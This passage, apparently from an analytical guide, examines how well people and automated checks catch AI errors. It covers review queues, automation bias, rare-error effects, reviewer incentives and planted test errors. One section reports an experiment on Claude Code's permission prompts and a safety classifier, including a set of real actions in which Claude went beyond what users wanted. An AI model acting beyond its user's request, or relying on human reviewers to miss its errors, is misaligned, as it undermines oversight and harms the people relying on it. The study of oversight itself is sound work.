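All reviews had the same cost. Park and colleagues set the other two values, ease of repair and severity, by hand for each kind of error. A changed number got 1.00 for ease of repair because the source contains the right figure. An overstated scope got 0.09 because the evidence may show that a claim is too broad but not how to reword it. Severity ranged from 1 for a changed number to 3 for a mismatched conclusion.

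With capacity to review 20% of the answers, each queue contained 144. Even if all 144 were wrong, 60% of the 360 wrong answers would go unreviewed. Almost all the answers in both queues were wrong, but the queues differed in how many errors a fixed set of rules could then repair from the data.

| Ranking | Wrong answers not reviewed | Wrong answers left after repair | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
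| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% | about 32 |
| Chance of error | 60.5% | 88.1% | about 43 |
| Review value | 60.0% | 71.6% | about 102 |

Ranking by risk found far more errors than random selection but repaired only about 11 more. Ranking by review value found almost the same number of errors as ranking by risk and repaired more than twice as many. To rule out a better estimate of risk as the cause, Park and colleagues also multiplied a single set of risk scores by ease of repair. The share of wrong answers left after repair fell from 76.7% to 60%, the lowest possible.

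Despite the gain, the severity-weighted share of wrong answers that went unreviewed rose from 54.9% to 66.8%. In one run, the review-value queue included 93% of the changed numbers and none of the overstated claims. The severe errors were mostly hard to repair, and multiplying by severity didn't fully offset that.

The test favours ranking by review value, because the kind of error determined the ranking and also largely determined whether the rules could repair an answer. When Park and colleagues raised their hand-set values for ease of repair, the ranking's advantage shrank, and with the largest increase it disappeared. No people took part, so the result doesn't show how many errors a real reviewer would fix.

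The measure also doesn't count the benefit of stopping an answer that nobody can repair. In the office, this could be the most valuable thing a reviewer does. If the lawyer sees that a clause exposes the company to unlimited liability, she can refuse to send it even if she has no better wording. The office should therefore count a case as worth reviewing if the reviewer can correct it or stop it, and value the review by the loss it would prevent. An invoice that nobody can verify should come lower in the queue, however suspicious it looks.

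### Confident errors

Checking only the answers below a confidence threshold misses any errors the system made with high confidence. In Li's test, 966 answers had a confidence above about 93%. Their average confidence was 98.4%, which implies about 15 errors, but 25 were wrong. Anyone who accepted all 966 without checking them would have missed those 25, though most of the model's errors were among its less confident answers.

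Asking the system several times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. If it mistakes a supplier's order number for the amount due, it may do so in all ten readings, which would make self-consistency perfect. The office can add rules that don't depend on confidence, such as checking every payment to a new account. It also needs to check a random sample of accepted cases, or it will not discover what the system's confident errors have in common.

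### Long outputs

An invoice amount is a single short answer, but a research memo may contain 80 claims and thousands of tokens. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, combines three measures for a whole output: the average uncertainty of the tokens, the least certain token, and a measure that gives extra weight to places where two tokens were almost equally likely. These measures can give different results. One wrong figure barely changes the average over a long memo, while the least certain token may be an unusual name that the system got right.

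Even a good score for the whole memo wouldn't show the reviewer where to look. With a score for each claim, she could start with the most doubtful ones. But no score would help her find an omission, such as a missing competitor.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that when an AI agent works in many steps, handing over to a person is most useful before the agent does something it can't undo. For example, an agent that is unsure which customer records are duplicates should ask before it deletes any. It may need only one answer before it can carry on by itself. The best question is the one whose answer would most help the agent decide what to do next, even if it is less sure about something else.

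### Scores that mean different things

The same score can also be informative for one kind of task and nearly useless for another. In June 2026, Yang studied how to choose which AI answers to verify when the budget doesn't cover them all. Three small or older models wrote solutions to 500 programming problems, and two of them also answered 5,000 maths problems. Yang divided each answer's uncertainty score by the expected cost of checking it and compared two policies. One used a single threshold for all answers, while the other sorted the answers into four groups by cost and set a threshold for each group.

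In code written by the model Qwen3-8B, 71% of the solutions in the most expensive group were wrong, compared with 42% in the cheapest. Within the most expensive group, the confidence score was barely related to whether a solution was wrong. The single threshold selected 31% of the cheapest group for checking but only 15% of the most expensive. Separate thresholds selected about 19% of each.

Yang measured success by the share of checked answers that turned out to be wrong. With a budget of 20% of the cost of checking everything, the results were:

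| Task and model | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 66.1% |
| Code, LLaMA3-8B | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 61.0% |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 38.4% | 30.8% |
| Maths, LLaMA3-8B | 77.4% | 75.8% |

Separate thresholds helped with code, by as much as 17 percentage points at a smaller budget, but often hurt with maths. Sorting by cost is useful only if the groups differ in how informative the score is or how common errors are. Yang therefore suggests trying both policies on labelled cases first, and using separate thresholds only if they do at least as well on those cases and the groups differ enough. This approach kept most of the gains on code and avoided the losses on maths.

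Invoices and contract clauses with the same 95% confidence may therefore have quite different error rates, so the office shouldn't put both in one queue by raw confidence. But each additional group needs its own labelled cases. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of accepted clauses are wrong, using a single threshold, the office would need 299 accepted clauses with no errors. At 12 clauses a week, collecting them would take almost six months even if the system accepted every clause, and a single error would raise the number needed to more than 470.

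## How often people catch AI errors

The office assumes that its clerk catches 70% of wrong invoices, but nobody has measured this. Her records aren't enough to calculate the figure, because they include only the errors she caught. To measure her detection rate, d, someone has to give her invoices with known errors, without telling her which they are, and count how many she catches.

A small test may be enough. If the checker catches 14 of 20 wrong invoices, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from 46% to 88%. Checking breaks even at a detection rate of 30%, so the office can keep the check. If she catches only 4 of the 20, the interval runs from 6% to 44%, which includes the break-even rate, so the office needs a longer test.

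The test gives a rate but not a reason. Suppose the AI system enters $4,100 for an order that should have cost $1,400, and the clerk approves it. There are at least five possible explanations:

- **Automation bias.** The order form in front of her says $1,400, but she assumes the system has a reason for its figure.
- **Rarity.** The last 300 invoices were all correct, so she expects this one to be correct too and barely looks.
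- **Fatigue.** She has been checking invoices since eight in the morning.
- **Lack of knowledge.** The supplier agreed to the lower price in an email she has never seen.
- **Plausible false information.** The system's entry mentions a surcharge for urgent delivery. She would have believed the same story from a colleague.

A break might cure the fatigue, but it won't show her the email.

### One dangerous command

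Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each command before running it. In its *auto mode*, another AI model, called a classifier, selects which commands to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two arrangements in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

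Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. So a reviewer can add less to an automatic check than her average detection rate suggests, if both tend to miss the same errors.

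Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. Fatigue could explain the difference, but so could the earlier harmless prompts, which gave testers good reason to expect another harmless one. A break just before the dangerous command would help separate the two explanations. If rested testers still approved it, the harmless prompts would be the likelier cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

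The setting was artificial, and it isn't clear which way that skewed the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. An engineer whose own work is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtly wrong one.

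Anthropic's figures, by contrast, come from real work but don't measure the detection rate, d. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could mean that they click without reading or that few commands are dangerous. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. However, users reject 39% of the plans in which Claude sets out what it intends to do, so they are evidently willing to object. This isn't a detection rate either, since a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach. Judging a plan also depends on her own aims, which she knows better than anyone, whereas judging a command may require her to foresee what a line of code will do to a system she didn't build.

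Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that manual approval is also weak outside the experiment. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do different work.

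Anthropic had an interest in all these results, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The experiment also didn't measure how often the classifier blocked acceptable commands, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

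Anthropic had earlier reported, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that a previous version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It caught 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. That sample is small, but the rate is not far from the 89% in the experiment.

The same post concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people check such changes much more carefully than the testers checked their prompts. They may well do so, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

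### When errors are rare

In *visual search*, the task of finding an object among others, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment with simulated baggage in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, and calls the effect stubborn.

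People could miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling a target from a harmless object, which would be a loss of *sensitivity*. Or they could see just as well but demand more evidence before reporting a target, which would be a change of *criterion*. To find out which happens, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", which is a very large change. Sensitivity showed no reliable change.

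Part of this shift is sensible. Suppose the clerk's suspicion of each invoice is a number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for correct invoices and on 2 for wrong ones. As before, stopping a wrong invoice saves $460 after the cost of the repair, and stopping a correct one costs $30. She should stop an invoice if $460 times the chance that it is wrong exceeds $30 times the chance that it is correct.

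| Error rate | Stop if suspicion is above | Wrong invoices caught | Correct invoices stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.58 | 66% | 5.7% |
| 0.2% | 2.74 | 23% | 0.3% |

When the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the clerk's detection rate falls from 66% to 23%, although her eyesight and effort are the same and she is working in the way that costs the office least. The errors she misses fall from 6.8 to 1.5 per 1,000 invoices, a little over fourfold instead of tenfold.

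The shift is dangerous when errors are rare and very expensive. One in 5,000 of the agent's deletions in the production database was a mistake, at a cost of $200,000. If an engineer could judge deletions as well as the clerk judges invoices, and each false alarm cost $30, she should stop about one deletion in five and would catch 87% of the mistakes. Probably no one would stop that many after a thousand harmless deletions, because they would have seen how rare errors are but might never have seen what one costs.

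Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A clerk rarely learns at once whether she was right, so these experiments may exaggerate the effect in an office. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, so the average may be too high. Participants searched pictures or arrays of shapes and letters, which is only partly like comparing two figures on a screen.

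The low-prevalence effect is also different from losing concentration. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older experiments on vigilance used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, while someone who screens medical images can look at each one for as long as she likes. In an office, a clerk who watches payments scroll past can miss a bad one because her mind wandered for a moment, but if she has an invoice in front of her, she misses the error because she decided to stop looking.

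### Wrong advice and where it comes from

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to the other half.

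Blinded reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three recommendations were the same for both groups, so the flawed cases probably account for nearly all the difference, which would be about 28 points on those cases. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

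Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not necessarily automation bias. A physician who reads a convincing but false argument for a diagnosis may believe it no matter who wrote it. Both groups in the trial received their advice from ChatGPT, so comparing them can't show whether the source mattered.

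Another control group, given the same flawed recommendations but told they came from an experienced colleague, would settle this. If those physicians did just as badly, the false information would be enough to explain the result. If they did better, the difference between the two groups would measure how much more people defer to a machine. A group with no advice would also be useful, because some of the 14-point difference may have arisen because correct advice helped the error-free group, not because flawed advice harmed the other.

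An older experiment made nearly this comparison. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

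Both groups of physicians did far worse when the advice was wrong, and labeling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their diagnoses about as much as when they didn't. Office reviewers saying they don't trust the AI is therefore weak evidence that they catch its errors. The label may still have had a small effect that a study of this size would miss.

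The results also give a rough detection rate. Radiologists reached the right diagnosis on about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians on 38%. Among the radiologists, 28% got both such cases right and 28% got neither. Gaube and colleagues stress the differences between individuals, but with two cases each, luck alone would produce much of that variation. If every radiologist had exactly a 50% chance on each case, a quarter would get both right and a quarter would get both wrong. The office would need to test each reviewer on far more than two known errors to distinguish skill from luck.

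Experience helps people catch AI errors, but even very experienced people miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment had no group that received the same suggestions from a human, so the objection to the trial by Qazi and colleagues applies here too, although the result is often taken as a clear measurement of automation bias.

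What the office should do depends on which explanation is correct. If its reviewers trust machines too much, it could train them to be more sceptical. If a plausible mistake from anyone would fool them, they need evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's account, such as the original order form. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with the help of ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Those who also saw the system's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation, derived from three other AI models, scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. This result doesn't settle which explanation is correct, because a warning that a particular recommendation looks doubtful would help under either.

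### Reviewing drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied how people check finished drafts, which is closer to the office's work than diagnosing a case with optional advice. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before sending them. Four drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, these were a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's dangerous diabetes complication as a stomach bug.

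The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, 66.6% of the flawed AI drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of these physicians sent each flawed draft unedited, and at least 65% missed each error. So at least a fifth edited each flawed draft but left the error in place. An office that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers.

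It is less clear why the physicians missed the errors. Biro and colleagues suggest automation bias, burnout and a loss of vigilance after a run of good drafts. But the study had no comparison group of physicians writing replies without the AI, and a busy doctor might have overlooked the blood clot in her own reply too. More than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, probably a higher rate than in a system a hospital would keep using. If errors were rarer in practice, the low-prevalence effect would push detection below a third.

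Two of the four drafts were wrong mainly because of what they left out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that these physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, whereas AI reviewers in the paper's own tests were close to chance on omissions. With only four flawed drafts, the physicians' result is suggestive at most.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

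A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before thinking about the case may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. The obvious remedy is to have her give her own answer first.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with photographs of skin. In one experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had to name a wider range of skin conditions. Everyone judged 12 images with help from an AI system that was right about four times in five. Some people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Others saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden.

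The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment, but it may have changed who repeated the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher when the AI went first, which could be chance. Among physicians who also received a written explanation from a language model, it was 19 points higher. Xu describes this as a form of automation bias in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

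The 19-point difference amounts to only three or four physicians, because the study divided them among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each group. The measure is also crude, because a physician who doesn't recognise a rash will misdiagnose it when the AI is wrong, even without deferring to the AI. Random assignment should spread such physicians evenly between the two orders, but it doesn't do so reliably in groups this small.

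Wrong suggestions barely lowered physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues also take as evidence that expertise protects them. But the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, since their first diagnosis, made without the AI, was right only 11.5% of the time. The public had an easier task, and their accuracy could fall further. When the AI was wrong, it dropped by 14.6 points if they saw only the AI's prediction and by 21.1 if they also read a language model's explanation. Better evidence that expertise protects physicians is that 320 medical students who did the same task were more often deferential to the AI than the physicians were.

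A trial of diagnosis from written cases found no advantage in clinicians answering before they saw the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 set up for discussing cases. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did better by 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

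These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. The AI alone scored 87% in the trial, well above the unaided clinicians, so deferring to it would usually raise a clinician's score. Some evidence also shows that people give good AI advice too little weight. A reviewer's detection rate depends only on the cases where the AI is wrong, which make up a small part of an overall score. Showing reviewers the AI's answer first can therefore improve an office's work on average while making the reviewers worse at catching errors.

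Answering before seeing the AI's output may help most when errors are rare. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people searched mammograms in which cancers were rare. They missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the computer's markings than when the markings were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms.

Everett and colleagues found that the AI's answers can lean towards the clinician's, just as hers can lean towards the AI's. In a sample of cases where the clinician had answered first, all three of her initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time. When the AI had answered first, they did so 3% of the time. If the two opinions are meant to be independent, neither side should see the other's answer before giving its own.

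For invoices, answering before seeing the AI's output takes almost no extra work. The clerk can type the amount from the original document before the screen shows the system's entry, and the software can flag any difference. She will then miss an error only if she misreads the document in the same way as the system. For the research memo, answering first would mean doing the research, which is the work the office used the AI to avoid.

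### What this does to the invoices

A $3 check of an invoice saves $10 multiplied by the detection rate. The table shows what the check would save if the clerk caught errors only as often as the people in these studies did.

| Reviewers | Detection rate | Saving per $3 check |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | about 5% | $0.50 |
| Testers, all sessions (Anthropic) | 13.6% | $1.36 |
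| Physicians reviewing drafts (Biro and colleagues) | about 33% | $3.34 |
| Non-radiologists with wrong advice (Gaube and colleagues) | 38% | $3.80 |
| Radiologists with wrong advice (Gaube and colleagues) | 50% | $5.00 |

If people catch only 13.6% of errors, the check loses $1.64 per invoice, and the break-even error rate rises from 0.9% to 4.4%. The lawyer's check of a contract clause would also lose money, since it costs $150 and would save only $109.

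The 13.6% figure doesn't apply directly to the clerk, because her check takes much longer. At $30 an hour, her $3 check takes six minutes, while someone can approve a permission prompt in a second or two. A glance that costs two cents and catches 13.6% of errors is excellent value on an invoice. But the office loses money if it pays for a six-minute check and the reviewer only glances at the invoice. This can easily happen if the office measures the time its reviewers spend but not the errors they catch.

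Even a reviewer who misses most errors can save more than she costs if the office gives her the invoices most likely to be wrong. The system gets 15.5% of the photographed handwritten invoices wrong, so at a detection rate of 13.6%, checking one saves $10.54 on average, over three times the cost of the check. Her detection rate would probably be higher on these invoices too, because about one in six would contain an error, instead of one in fifty.

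## What makes reviewers keep looking

The office pays its clerk for six minutes per invoice whether she reads it or only glances at it. Suppose she would pay $1 to avoid the tedium of reading an invoice and $20 to avoid the embarrassment of missing an error. With a 2% error rate and a detection rate of 0.7, careful reading saves the office an average of $7 per invoice but is worth only 28 cents to her. She is therefore better off glancing, even if she isn't tired and doesn't overtrust the AI.

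If a reviewer chooses how hard to look, her detection rate depends on what she gains by looking, so it can change whenever the AI or her pay changes.

### Why a rational worker might stop checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. If she delegates, she decides how hard to check the result, and she redoes the task if she finds an error. She gains from success, loses from failure, and dislikes effort. Her employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

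One paper proves that a person's best choice is always to do the work by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A very small difference in skill can change which of these is best.

In the main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right. A success is worth 8 to her and a failure is worth -6. Working by hand gives her 4.5 minus the cost of her effort, while delegating blindly gives her 3.1. If she is a very poor checker, she should delegate blindly whenever her effort cost exceeds 1.4. Two such workers with effort costs of 1.39 and 1.41 are almost identical, but the first does every task herself and the second accepts everything the AI produces. Under the example's stakes for the employer, the first worker is worth about 7.1 per task to the employer and the second 4.9.

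Becoming a better checker can also make a worker less valuable. The table shows the same example for a worker whose cost of manual work is 1.2.

| How she works | Tasks done correctly | Value to her | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75.0% | 3.30 | 7.14 |
| Delegates, catches 25% of errors | 71.5% | 3.30 | 6.38 |
| Delegates, catches 37% of errors | 74.7% | 3.54 | 7.14 |
| Delegates, catches 60% of errors | 80.8% | 4.27 | 8.69 |

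A worker who is very poor at checking AI output does the work by hand. Once she can catch about 25% of errors with reasonable effort, delegating becomes as attractive to her as working by hand, and she switches. Between about 25% and 37%, she is better off than before, but her employer is worse off. Above about 37%, both gain.

A better AI system can have the same effect. If it got 70% of tasks right instead of 65%, poor checkers would delegate blindly when manual work cost them more than 0.7. Those with costs between 0.7 and 1.4 would stop working by hand, and their success rate would fall from 75% to 70%.

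The jumps are sudden because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best by delegating all of them or none. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rose faster as she delegated more, the change became gradual, but some workers still delegated more than was good for their employer.

The evidence for the model is thin. Huang and colleagues applied it to one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays, counting a reading as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 right alone and 15 with the AI's help, which cut the time taken by about a third. The AI alone got 14 right. The model predicts this pattern, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues offer the result only as an illustration.

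In the model, more workers check when their employer can observe checking and pays for it directly. The office's software could record whether the clerk opened the original invoice, but not whether she compared the amounts. Most employers would have to pay for results instead.

### Why careful checking gets more expensive

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a *human-AI contracting paradox*, in which motivating people to oversee an AI system costs more as the system becomes more reliable. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company might therefore sensibly delay adopting better AI, give up oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

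Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their simplest example, a reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. She catches an error with probability e, so her effort is also her detection rate, and it costs her e²/2, which we can count in dollars. Her employer pays her an amount R for each item that is correct after her review. An item is wrong only if the AI made an error and she missed it, so her expected gain per item is

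R × (1 − p × (1 − e)) − e²/2

She raises her effort until the pay from a little more would only just make up for the extra work, which happens when e = R × p. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer has to pay 0.5 ÷ p per correct item.

| Error rate | Pay per correct item | Expected pay if she never looks | Extra pay from an effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.50 | $0.25 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.50 | $0.25 |
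| 0.1% | $500 | $499.50 | $0.25 |

The reviewer's effort costs her 12.5 cents and earns her 25 cents at every error rate. She would receive the rest of her pay without looking, because it is for the AI's correct answers.

Yin and colleagues prove that the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p when pay rises linearly with accuracy, and at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p under any pay rule based only on the accuracy of the finished items. The second proof also covers risk-averse reviewers, but it assumes that pay is never negative and never falls when more items are correct. For a reviewer who cares only about her average pay, cutting p from 1% to 0.1% raises the second minimum by half instead of tenfold, but that minimum still has no upper limit.

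The second proof covers a single pay rule that has to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better. If p is 1%, for example, the employer could pay about $82 for each batch of 100 items that contains no errors. By the same formulas, this also produces an effort of 0.5, at an average cost of 50 cents an item. But someone else would have to find the right answer for all 100 items, and the reviewer would lose her bonus on about 39% of batches, often through bad luck.

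Paying for corrections would be simpler. If p is 1% and the reviewer earns $50 for each genuine error she corrects, she again chooses an effort of 0.5, but the cost is only 25 cents an item. The theorems don't rule this out, because her pay depends on whether she changed the answer as well as on whether the final answer is right. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the reward has to be $500, and she earns it about once in 2,000 items. The employer also has to know p to set the reward, and learns nothing about the errors she misses.

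Some firms may decide that careful work is no longer worth its price. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes satisfactory work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose a careful worker always succeeds, a careless one succeeds 80% of the time, and each success is worth $100 to the firm. The worker needs $10 to make up for the effort of careful work and $6 for careless work. If the firm pays only for successes, it has to offer $20 per success to get careful work, because a careless worker saves $4 of effort but loses a fifth of her pay on average. The firm's profit is then $80, compared with $74 if it settles for careless work at a wage of $6.

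Now suppose AI cuts the worker's effort cost to $9 for careful work and $2 for careless work. Being careless saves the worker $7, so the firm would have to pay $35 for careful work and would keep only $65. It does better to pay $2 for careless work and make $78. Both sides are worse off than before, because profit has fallen from $80 to $78 and the worker's gain from $10 to nothing. The firm might like to ban the AI, but that won't help if workers can use it without permission.

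### Paying people to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose adding *planted test items*, cases with a known error that the employer mixes in with the real ones. The reviewer earns a bonus for each planted error she corrects. If 2% of items are planted and the bonus is $25, her expected gain per item is 2% × $25 × e − e²/2, where e is her effort, and it is highest when e is 0.5. The bonuses then cost the employer an average of 2% × 0.5 × $25, or 25 cents an item, whatever the AI's error rate. The employer also pays for her base pay and for making the planted items.

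The office could do this by changing the amount on a few invoices before the clerk sees them. The software would have to restore the correct amount afterwards, or each planted error she missed would become a wrong payment.

This works only if she can't tell planted errors from real cases without checking them. Suppose she recognises a third of the planted items at a glance. The other two thirds make up about 1.3% of the remaining items, so the best level of effort for her on the remaining items falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. To restore it, the office has to raise the bonus from $25 to about $37. If she recognises every planted item, she has no financial reason to check anything else.

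Yin and colleagues suggest reusing AI mistakes that people have corrected as test items, since these look exactly like real errors. But this collection leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. If the clerk has never caught a duplicate invoice, her test items will include none, and she could earn every bonus while missing every duplicate in her real work.

The bonus could also make her too suspicious. If she earned it just for flagging an invoice, she could flag every one, so the office should pay only when she supplies the right amount. Even then, planted errors may make her expect mistakes more often than they occur. In the earlier example with a 0.2% error rate, the office's costs were lowest when she caught only 23% of errors. If planted items lead her to act as though 2% of invoices were wrong, she will catch 66%. That saves the office another 40 cents per invoice, but the additional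 false alarms cost about $1.60.

Planted errors are therefore a poor way to make people check reliable, low-stakes work more strictly. They make more sense for the deletions in the production database, where the engineer should stop far more often than she would from experience alone.

### Planted bombs

Airports have used planted test items for decades. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system tells the officer immediately whether it was planted. The European Union requires extra training for officers who catch too few of the planted threats, and some airports also reward or penalise officers based on their results.

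*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest test of whether officers' results on planted images reflect how well they catch real prohibited items. It covers about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch the real items. Another team had earlier found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in a second.

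Scores on the planted images are better for comparing officers than for estimating how many real threats they catch. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), an earlier account of the same study, reports that officers caught 79.5% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images.

Unrealistic images may explain part of the difference. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 planted images, and the officers judged 34% unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag. The officers had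 learned what to look for and could ask the software to show them the threat, so they would probably recognise fewer images as fake during normal work.

Officers may also come to recognize the planted images. In Buser's data, the share they caught rose over the four years, and the scores became less useful for telling officers apart. At first, a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers, required 92 planted images per officer. By the last six months, it required 205. Buser recommends replacing some of the images regularly, for example 10% a year.

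Judging individual reviewers this way would take an office months. If two clerks split 800 invoices a week, with planted errors in 2%, each would see about eight planted errors a week. Buser and colleagues give 100 as a rough minimum, which each clerk would reach in about three months if invoices were like baggage. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. By their formula, 0.9 would take about 390 planted errors, or almost a year.

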